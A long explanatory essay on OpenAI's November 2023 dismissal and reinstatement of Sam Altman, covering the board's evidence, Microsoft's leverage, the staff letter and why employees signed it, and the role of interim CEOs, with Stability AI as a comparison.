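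Altman also tried to get D'Angelo off the board. In April 2023 he emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed to disqualify someone only for close involvement with a company that trained its own competing models, and Quora trained none. Brockman then gave a different reason. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

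Sutskever was an uncertain ally for Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

By then Sutskever had told the three outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page document and sent it only to those three, in an email that disappeared after being read. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way "to make them disappear".

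### What the directors held against Altman

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single incident. Fortune (2026) reports that she described problems with Altman's honesty and candour, and his resistance to board oversight.

McCauley's deposition is more specific. Heath quotes her confirming six incidents that contributed to the decision, including Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board and his failure to tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another was his failure to disclose that a version of GPT-4 had gone out for testing in India without review by the joint safety board. She also said he had falsely claimed that she wanted Toner to leave.

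In the other two incidents, Altman allegedly gave false assurances about safety reviews. One concerned additions to GPT-4, and the other concerned what lawyers had said about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Four of the six incidents therefore involved safety oversight.

The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. He had not told them, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial, reports Altman's testimony that he had held the position temporarily, because any other member of the executive team would have faced adverse tax consequences, and that he had never received money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His answer addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not his failure to tell the board.

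The main weakness in the case against Altman was that the directors had checked so little of it. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, which she had heard from Lightcap, but did not check it with Lightcap. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the centre of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. When asked why he had not contacted other people named in the document, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

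Some of the complaints held up under later questioning. Murati repeated the GPT-4 Turbo allegation under oath, and McCauley knew firsthand whether she had said that Toner should go. Murati had also written a list of her complaints in September 2022, well before the crisis, and apparently shared it with Altman. It described "constant panic" and frequent changes of priority. She testified that her concerns were entirely about management, which counts against the view that the dismissal was a fight over safety.

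Altman told the court he was an honest and trustworthy businessman and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. A misunderstanding could explain any one of the incidents, but it is a less convincing explanation for so many. Still, the accusers were not fully independent of one another, since much of what Sutskever and the directors believed came from Murati.

### Five days in November

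On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim CEO, according to Field's (2026) Verge article, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. They also had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files, according to the live blog's account of Toner's evidence (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

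The next day the directors told Altman that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to say more. He testified that he warned them a blog post announcing this would throw the company into chaos, and that they said it was too late to stop. Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat, again without explanation, and soon resigned from the company, according to Lopatto (2026). OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would take over immediately while the board searched for a permanent successor.

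Sutskever testified that the board had chosen the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully. Outsiders could take it to mean almost anything, and people speculated about misconduct far worse than the directors had alleged. Meanwhile, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that Altman and Brockman were reportedly calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But Sutskever disagreed that the mission called for destroying the company at that time.

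Over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks. He was very unhappy about the proposal, while his colleagues were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner testified that a merger was worth considering among other difficult options, and that the board also discussed making Dario Amodei OpenAI's CEO.

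The directors were also talking to Altman about coming back. On Sunday, D'Angelo was trying to get them to agree on an arrangement, but Altman wrote to Murati that he and Nadella had rejected it and wanted to prepare a "plan b". That day the board stood by its decision in a statement and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

At about 2.30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati how the talks were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new CEO and wanted him in place that night. Altman asked why, then, they had spent all weekend saying they wanted him back.

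On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it would set up a new AI research group under Altman. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join him there. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The two sides announced a deal late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday 22 November in New York. This is probably why Good Morning America counts four days between Altman's dismissal and return, while others count five. Altman returned as CEO, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. But he had no board seat for the next few months, and outside lawyers investigated what had happened.

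### Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner. After the dismissal, he asked board members for specifics but could not get clear answers, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He suspected that "jealousies" had played a part.

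The words "not consistently candid" gave Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, no basis for judging whether Altman had committed fraud, misled a colleague or annoyed his directors. At the trial, Musk's lawyer suggested that the phrase was a definitive explanation, and the board's lawyers might similarly have said that Nadella had been told enough. Lopatto (2026), who describes the lawyer's argument, was unconvinced and recalled how much people had speculated about what the phrase meant.

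Microsoft had power because it could offer OpenAI's other employees the equipment and technology they needed for their work. A board that dismisses a CEO can usually expect most employees to stay, because the company owns these resources. But Microsoft ran the data centres that OpenAI used, and under a 2023 agreement it had rights to all of OpenAI's technology except artificial general intelligence, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Staff who moved to Microsoft could therefore probably have continued much of the same work.

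Nadella acted quickly on the offer. By 18 November, the day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing the paperwork for a new company for the team, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a competitor.

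Lightcap estimated in a message to Altman and Nadella that the move would cost $25 billion in compensation for employees' OpenAI shares, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Even the lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella may therefore have preferred to restore Altman at OpenAI, but the directors could not safely assume that Nadella was bluffing.

Nadella later said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power, sold access to its models and built products on them. He told the court that he had wanted to reassure customers that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, took the remark as a claim of complete control and called it "terrifying", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She has children with Musk and testified for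 his side, but under either interpretation, the remark supports the view that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI more easily than OpenAI could without Microsoft.

OpenAI could not easily have found another supplier. Sutskever told the judge that the difference between AI with and without substantial funding was "the difference between an ant and a cat", because without money there is "no big computer".

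### What the WilmerHale review settled

After Altman's return, Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board and formed a committee to oversee a review of the events surrounding his removal. Taylor announced in an update to OpenAI's notice of Altman's return (2023) that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review and said that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

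The review found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a CEO for conduct that does not oblige it to do so. The review therefore did not clear Altman of misleading the directors or find that they had broken any rule by firing him.

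Taylor said the lawyers concluded that the directors acted in good faith but did not anticipate some of the instability that followed. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), he also said the directors' concerns were not about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to customers and partners. He called the dispute "simply a breakdown in trust".

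That description is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, because most of the incidents on it involved safety oversight. Perhaps the directors objected to being misled about safety reviews but did not believe that any particular product was dangerous, which would fit Shear's statement. But a board cannot supervise safety without being able to trust what the CEO says about safety reviews, whether or not the products are dangerous.

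OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with each allegation. McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, partly because she recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed him for a board seat, Taylor mentioned his long connection with Altman. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. The review is good evidence that the old board acted honestly, but weaker evidence that Altman did, because the new directors had taken office in the deal that brought him back.

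### Could better planning have kept Altman out?

The vague announcement was the easiest mistake to avoid. The directors could have described two or three incidents without naming the people who reported them, and their Sunday statement was clearer than Friday's. They may have held back to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision.

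But the lack of an explanation does not fully account for the board's failure, because the two insiders who knew the case best also changed sides. Sutskever had written the document against Altman. Murati had supplied the screenshots, and the directors had gone through their reasons with her. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

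A settled successor might have reduced that fear. The directors appointed Murati without making sure she would defend the decision, approached Anthropic's leaders the same weekend and had turned to Shear by Sunday night. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had waited to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The remark also reflects badly on the board, which had made its plan depend on Murati before it had her public support. If the directors had asked for that support first and she had refused, they would have known to find someone else or wait.

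Waiting was risky too, because each new person who knew of the plan could have warned Altman, and new directors could have ended his opponents' majority. Sutskever still called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had also wrongly expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way".

The need for secrecy explains why the directors did not spend weeks interviewing employees, but not why they failed to call Nadella shortly before the announcement. By then they had signed the dismissal, so Altman could not have stopped it by rearranging the board. A call might not have won Nadella over, because he valued the team that had built OpenAI's technology and had good commercial reasons to keep it together under Altman. But a call would have given the directors a chance to learn what he would do and to ask him to wait a few days before offering anyone a job.

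The board could also have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated. WilmerHale's review took about three months, and OpenAI would have needed a credible leader throughout. Employees might have rebelled anyway, but waiting for findings is easier to accept than a final decision without reasons, and Altman would have had a chance to respond.

Sutskever's change of mind weakened the board mainly because he was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI. Without him, the other directors had no realistic hope of persuading the company's researchers that the decision to remove Altman came from people who understood their work. They still had the votes to keep Shear in office, since Altman and Brockman were off the board and Sutskever was outnumbered three to one.

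OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was the one cause that no plan made that autumn could have removed. It had grown over four years of investment and contracts, and finding comparable computing power elsewhere would have taken far longer than a weekend. Brockman testified that he had first expected to start a new company with Altman, so the founders would have had an alternative even without Nadella. But their new company would have needed money and chips, which Microsoft already had.

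On balance, the dependence put the board in a weak position, and poor preparation led it to lose within days. Better planning would probably have given the directors more time and a fairer hearing. But it could have kept Altman out only if Murati or another respected leader had stood by the decision and enough researchers had stayed. The trial evidence does not show that both were likely.

### The board after Altman's return

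D'Angelo was the only director who voted for the dismissal and kept his seat. Taylor became chair, and Summers took the third seat on the initial board. Nadella and Altman exchanged texts about possible directors, and Microsoft put forward 14 names. None of them joined at first. The board later elected only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, in March 2024. Altman regained his seat the same month.

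Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, had eight directors, including Altman. Courthouse News reports that the operating company's board had the same members except Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself as CEO, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so".

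Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. The previous directors had considered him in 2023 for the safety seat, which they never managed to fill.

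## Why did OpenAI's staff side with Altman?

Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees not to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal. By the end of the next working day, Monday 20 November 2023, almost all of them, including Sutskever, had threatened to resign over it.

### The letter and its signatures

In a letter to the board, the employees demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman be reinstated. They also wanted new independent directors. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board earlier that year.

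InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories as saying they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". According to The Guardian, they would go "imminently, unless all current board members resign". The word "may" meant that nobody had committed to leaving, despite the letter's urgent wording.

The employees mostly complained about how the directors had behaved. They objected to the process behind the dismissal and to the replacement of Murati as interim CEO within two days. They also accused the board of saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

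Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because the number rose all day. Wired first reported 490, according to Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The number had reached about 600 when Vance, Ludlow and Savov wrote *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) shows that Wired later raised its count to more than 730. The best final figure comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which reported that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of Monday.

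Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures from 700 employees, or 72%. Most outlets put the staff at about 770, which would make it 66%. Field's total of more than 750 "within days" probably includes people who signed after Monday. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, so even 747 may be slightly too high.

Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In texts with Murati between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits", Field writes. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. "For real this time?" he asked, and she answered that Sutskever had signed "our petition". The letter was therefore not simply a spontaneous protest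 by junior staff, although hundreds of people still had to decide for themselves whether to sign.

### Why people signed

Some employees were clearly loyal to Altman. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor resigned on the day of the dismissal, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Hundreds of others posted hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media. These posts are weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman, because posting was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning and the slogan was about the staff rather than him.

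Anger at the board's silence gave employees a reason to sign the letter even if they had doubts about Altman. At a company meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever said he could not disclose details, according to 中国企业家杂志's account of Karen Hao's book. Few employees would have known the outside directors well enough to trust them without an explanation. OpenAI had once held office hours where staff could talk to directors, but these lapsed during the pandemic.

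Many also feared the company would collapse. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Hassabis and Musk. Each person who expected colleagues to leave had less reason to stay, so the fear of departures could itself cause more of them.

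Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Most had received shares under contracts introduced after OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer, which would let employees sell shares to investors at a set price. The offer reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after his return.

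Lightcap estimated that Microsoft would have to pay $25 billion for the employees' shares. That is an average of about $32 million for each of 770 people, although early employees presumably held far more than recent recruits. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

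Money explains why employees wanted the letter to succeed, but it explains less well why each of them signed. One signature among 747 hardly changed the chance that the tender offer would survive, so an employee who cared only about the money could have let colleagues sign and still sold shares.

Pressure from colleagues may have persuaded some of those people to sign. Wccftech, also relaying Business Insider, reports that some employees felt pressured to sign, and Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Nobody has shown how many signed for this reason. The incentive to sign was strongest late on Monday, when Altman could still return and a missing name had become easy to notice.

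Microsoft's promise of jobs made signing the letter safer rather than more desirable. The signatories wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to Black Enterprise. Business Insider's sources said most did not want those positions. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". These accounts are anonymous, and calling the threat a bluff was easier once nobody had to carry it out, but they fit the letter's cautious wording.

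This evidence suggests that the first people to resign did so mainly out of loyalty. Support probably spread so widely because employees feared for the company and their shares. Pressure mattered most for the last people to sign.

### Why each signature made the next one easier

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these motives combined. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in shares and salary if the board fired her for signing. If Microsoft hired her and replaced most of the value of her shares, she would lose only $100,000. She is angry with the board and wants to stand with her colleagues, so signing is worth $50,000 to her. The board could easily fire five critics but could not fire 500, so her risk of being fired falls as more people sign.

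| Colleagues who have signed | Chance that the board fires her | Expected loss without another job | Expected loss with Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 25% | 20% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 65% | 4% | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| 95% | 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If she has no other job to go to, she waits. Signing when only a quarter of her colleagues have signed would cost her an expected $200,000, four times what signing is worth to her, but she would sign if 65% of them already had. If everyone reasons as she does, nobody goes first and the letter fails, even though they would all sign once most of the company had. Economists call this a coordination problem: nobody signing and everybody signing are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what employees expect each other to do.

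With Microsoft's offer, her expected loss is below $50,000 in every row. She would sign even if she were the first, so her decision no longer depends on what she expects others to do.

OpenAI's employees differed in how angry they were and how much they could lose. Executives such as Murati were hard to replace, and by signing the letter early they made it safer for everyone else to sign. Wired's first count of 490 signatures was already 64% of the staff. By the time most outsiders heard about the letter, signing carried little risk, and not signing may have felt riskier.

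### What would have weakened the threat

In the same example, a fuller explanation from the board might have changed the outcome. If it had reduced the employee's anger enough that signing was worth only $30,000 to her, she would not have signed first even with Microsoft's offer, because her expected loss was $40,000. The board needed only to make the first few hundred people hesitate, not to convince everyone that Altman deserved to go.

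Microsoft's terms mattered too. If it had offered salaries but little for the lost shares, being fired might have cost her $600,000 instead of $100,000. Signing first would then have meant an expected loss of $240,000, so she would again have waited for a majority. The assurance the employees quoted mentioned only jobs. The directors could not set Microsoft's terms, but they could have publicly asked whether it would pay for the shares.

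The directors could also have waited until the tender offer was complete. Employees who had just sold some of their shares would have had less to lose from a change of CEO. Asking Thrive to commit to the sale without Altman was less likely to work, because Thrive reportedly wanted him back.

A confidential survey run by an outside firm would have let employees disagree without their colleagues or Altman finding out. It would have removed the pressure to sign, but the revolt would probably still have happened. Even if a third of the 747 signatories were reluctant, about 500 signed willingly, nearly two thirds of the company.

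The directors' remaining option was to treat the staff's threat to quit as a bluff, though they could not find out beforehand how many would leave. If most employees disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, many would have stayed at OpenAI under Shear. But if only a quarter had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 190 people, and the researchers competitors most wanted could have left most easily.

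### The signatories who later left

The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* says Reuters named the executives Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap among those threatening to leave. All three have since left OpenAI, but none in protest at Altman's removal.

Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded a competing start-up, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic the same month. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that the company that had united behind Altman six months earlier already looked like a distant memory. Murati resigned in September 2024, telling Altman only that morning. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman wrote to staff that he would not pretend it was natural for her departure to be "so abrupt". Lightcap announced in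 2026 that he was leaving.

Three departures in three years would not prove much by themselves, because people in this industry change jobs often. But Murati and Sutskever had both complained about Altman before they signed the letter. Sharing their colleagues' fear for OpenAI did not mean that they trusted him, or that the staff agreed about safety or the company's direction.

### Would it happen again?

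OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so at least 83% of them joined after the letter. They may be loyal to Altman because they chose to work for a company he led, but a workforce of that size is harder to organise over a weekend. It would also be much harder to hire as a group, because few companies could employ 4,500 people at once, give them enough computing power and compensate them for shares in a business worth far more than it was in 2023.

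Google DeepMind's staff were unhappy but did not revolt when Hassabis gave up the top job in August 2026. Researchers were already frustrated that Google was behind its competitors and that decisions between London and California were slow. Many left for start-ups, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Jeff Dean and three other senior engineers left together to found a company, not to make Google reverse a decision. David Silver, a leading researcher in London, had already left that year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion.

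Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of the lab and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Even so, no reported protest was comparable to OpenAI's letter.

Unlike OpenAI's staff, DeepMind's employees had no dismissal to reverse. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that the change had been at least a year in the making (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). A DeepMind researcher who disliked the new arrangement could accept an outside offer without persuading colleagues to come too. Microsoft's 2023 offer strengthened OpenAI employees' collective threat to leave because it covered all of them and included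 Altman. Separate offers to individuals tend to weaken such a threat, since the unhappiest people leave first.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff may now have more reason to challenge their leaders than to defend them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would put profits ahead of safety.

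This unease had been visible for months. In August, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source who said there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with his warning that AI could kill everyone (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Axios, 2026). Another researcher, Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). But they spoke as individuals and did not threaten to leave together.

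A collective threat to resign would be harder to organise now than in 2023. Altman's supporters had one demand, which the board could meet in a day, whereas today's worried employees disagree about whether to restrict releases or stop training. Signing the 2023 letter also helped protect the value of employees' shares. Demanding that a developer hold back a profitable model could lower that value, and Anthropic's staff can now see their share price every trading day. Employees who think the whole industry is moving too fast also can't easily solve the problem by joining another developer.

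The chief executives have also publicly accepted some of the criticism. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about slowing the pace. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and noted that it had accepted delays in training a recent model in order to improve security. Employees have less reason to revolt while they believe such promises.

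That could change quickly if a CEO released a model that senior researchers had openly called unsafe. Employees who disagree about long-term policy could still unite to demand its withdrawal. A few dozen specialists could cause serious delays by refusing to work on the next model, so they would not need 97% of the company to join them. At Anthropic, employees also have some voting power.

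## What can an interim CEO do?

When OpenAI's staff signed their letter on Monday 20 November 2023, the company already had its second interim CEO since Friday. An interim CEO leads a company while the board looks for a permanent successor. *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) includes anyone the board names "acting CEO" during that search.

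Most boards replace a CEO without appointing an interim. *Appointing an Interim CEO* (2018), a study by the investment firm PanAgora, counted 798 interim appointments among 10,537 CEO changes in the United States between 2000 and 2017, or about 8%. Interim appointments may be becoming more common. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* puts interim leaders at roughly 15% of new American CEOs in early 2025, up from around 9% a year earlier.

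### Full powers, little standing

Delaware's corporation law has no separate rules for interim CEOs. An officer's powers come from the company's bylaws and board, so an interim CEO can sign contracts, hire people and spend money just as a permanent one can, unless the board sets limits, such as requiring its approval for contracts above a certain size. The board can also replace an interim CEO as easily as it appointed one.

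Everyone who deals with an interim CEO knows that somebody else may soon be in charge. A supplier may not want to negotiate a five-year deal, and an executive who dislikes an instruction can stall until the successor arrives. Many interim CEOs also hold back by choice. Esade quotes one who did not want to "stack the company with expensive talent" just before the board named a permanent CEO.

### What cannot wait at a frontier developer

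Controlling the company's models is more urgent for an interim CEO than a new research strategy or a large acquisition, which can wait for the successor. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. On the first day, the interim CEO needs to know who can access the weights. If the board has fired the founder, the interim CEO also needs to have the security team close the founder's accounts. OpenAI seems to have cut off Altman's access quickly in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) describes a photograph he posted of himself holding a guest badge when he came to the office for talks two days after his dismissal.

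Staff also need to be paid, so if the founder was one of the few people who could authorise large payments, the company needs someone else who can do so before the next payday. Keeping staff is harder, because competitors will start trying to recruit them at once. An interim CEO can promise cash bonuses, but new shares usually need the board's approval.

An interim CEO also needs to pay computing suppliers on time and reassure them, but does not need to renegotiate their contracts. If a contract runs out during the search, a short extension may cost more per month but leaves the long-term choice to the successor.

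The most awkward of these decisions is whether to go ahead with releases that are already scheduled. Postponing one may suggest that the company is in trouble, while going ahead makes the interim CEO responsible for a model they may know little about. They also have to find out who can now approve the release under the company's safety rules.

### Murati's weekend in charge

Mira Murati looked like a sensible choice of interim CEO for OpenAI's board. As chief technology officer, she knew the staff and the systems, and she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. She testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other, but also that she wanted him to continue as CEO and had pressed the directors to explain the dismissal more fully (Bensinger and Babu, 2026).

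Someone can complain about a boss without wanting him fired, so Murati's position was not necessarily inconsistent. But it meant the board had appointed an interim CEO who disagreed with its decision. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and that she was "remarkably passive" after it.

Murati was active in her dealings with Altman, though. The two exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from Sunday evening. When the board published a statement that day defending its decision, she appears to have told Nadella that she would not sign it.

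She also tried to use her powers as interim CEO to bring Altman back. In their texts, she confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. The Conversation, citing Bloomberg, however, reported that she had planned to rehire Altman and Brockman but hadn't managed to. Both may be right, because an interim CEO can offer someone a job, but only the board could make Altman CEO again. The directors replaced her that night.

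### Shear's three days

Emmett Shear had never worked at OpenAI. Gizmodo notes that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had reportedly turned down the CEO job. Shear accepted it after a few hours' thought.

At about one o'clock on Monday morning he published a plan for his first 30 days, which Axios printed in full. He would hire an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment, speak to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as he could, and rebuild the management team. He said he would push for changes to OpenAI's governance if necessary. He also wrote that the board, which had just hired him, had handled Altman's removal "very badly".

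Shear had publicly supported slowing work on advanced AI, so some employees might have expected him to hold back products. He tried to reassure them by writing that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. His priority for the coming weeks was to keep serving customers.

Emmett Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. But Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reports that he threatened to quit unless the directors told him why they had fired Altman. Perhaps they gave him a summary on Sunday and he later wanted evidence. The threat was probably his best source of influence, because if he had left, the directors would have needed a fourth CEO within a week.

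Emmett Shear had almost no influence over OpenAI's staff, some of whom responded to the news of his appointment with an obscene emoji on the company's messaging system. By the end of his first full day, nearly all of them had threatened to leave. He stepped down after about 72 hours, according to Fortune (2023). The new board later commissioned an outside investigation, which had been the first item on his list of plans.

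### Stability AI after Emad Mostaque

The British company Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had a much calmer interim period in 2024, though it began in worse financial shape than OpenAI. Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* that Coatue Management, one of its largest investors, had written to demand that Mostaque, its co-founder and chief executive, step down, and that senior staff were leaving. The company had also looked for a buyer.

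Mostaque resigned as CEO and as a director on 22 March. The board named the chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, as interim co-CEOs. In a Stability AI statement, the chairman expressed "full confidence" in them and said the search for a permanent CEO was under way. Together they understood both the business and the technology, but only the board could have settled a disagreement between them.

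SPEEDA Edge describes Mostaque as controlling a majority of the shares, so he may have had the votes to force his return as CEO. Instead he said the company was in capable hands and that he would work on decentralised AI.

Stability AI had reportedly taken in less than $5 million in the first quarter while losing more than $30 million, and it owed cloud providers nearly $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. Less than four weeks into the job, Wong and Laforte laid off about 10% of the staff under a restructuring plan, SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI to lay off 10% of its staff* (2024) reported. The company kept releasing models. It had widened access to its new flagship model the day before the layoffs, according to The Verge's *Stability AI lays off roughly 10 percent of its workforce*, and in June it released a version anyone could download.

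The money to rescue the company came with new leaders. On 25 June, Stability AI (2024) announced an investment by a group that included Coatue and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, became CEO. SiliconANGLE covered the deal in *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024). Wong and Laforte returned to their old jobs after 95 days in charge. They had cut costs and kept products coming, but people investing tens of millions of dollars wanted to know who would run the company in the long term, and two of them took the top posts themselves.

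That December, Akkaraju said the company had no debt and that business had grown by triple digits, but he would not disclose revenue, Fortune (2024) reported. Because sales had been so low, even doubling them might have brought in less than $10 million a quarter. In August 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced that it had raised another $76 million, bringing the total under Akkaraju to $232 million. That would pay for a little over two days of Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract at full capacity. Stability AI now makes tools for the music, games and entertainment industries, and one of its directors contrasts this work with the "generalized AI" that others are building. The company survived its founder's departure by specialising, although its finances might have forced Mostaque to do the same.

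### Do companies do worse under interim CEOs?

Ballinger and Marcel studied 479 changes of CEO between 1996 and 1998, 89 of which involved an interim, according to He and Zhu (2017) in *Do Firms Use Interim CEO Position as a Testing Ground*. They found that companies performed worse while an interim served. The effect on performance and on the company's long-term survival depended on whether the interim also chaired the board.

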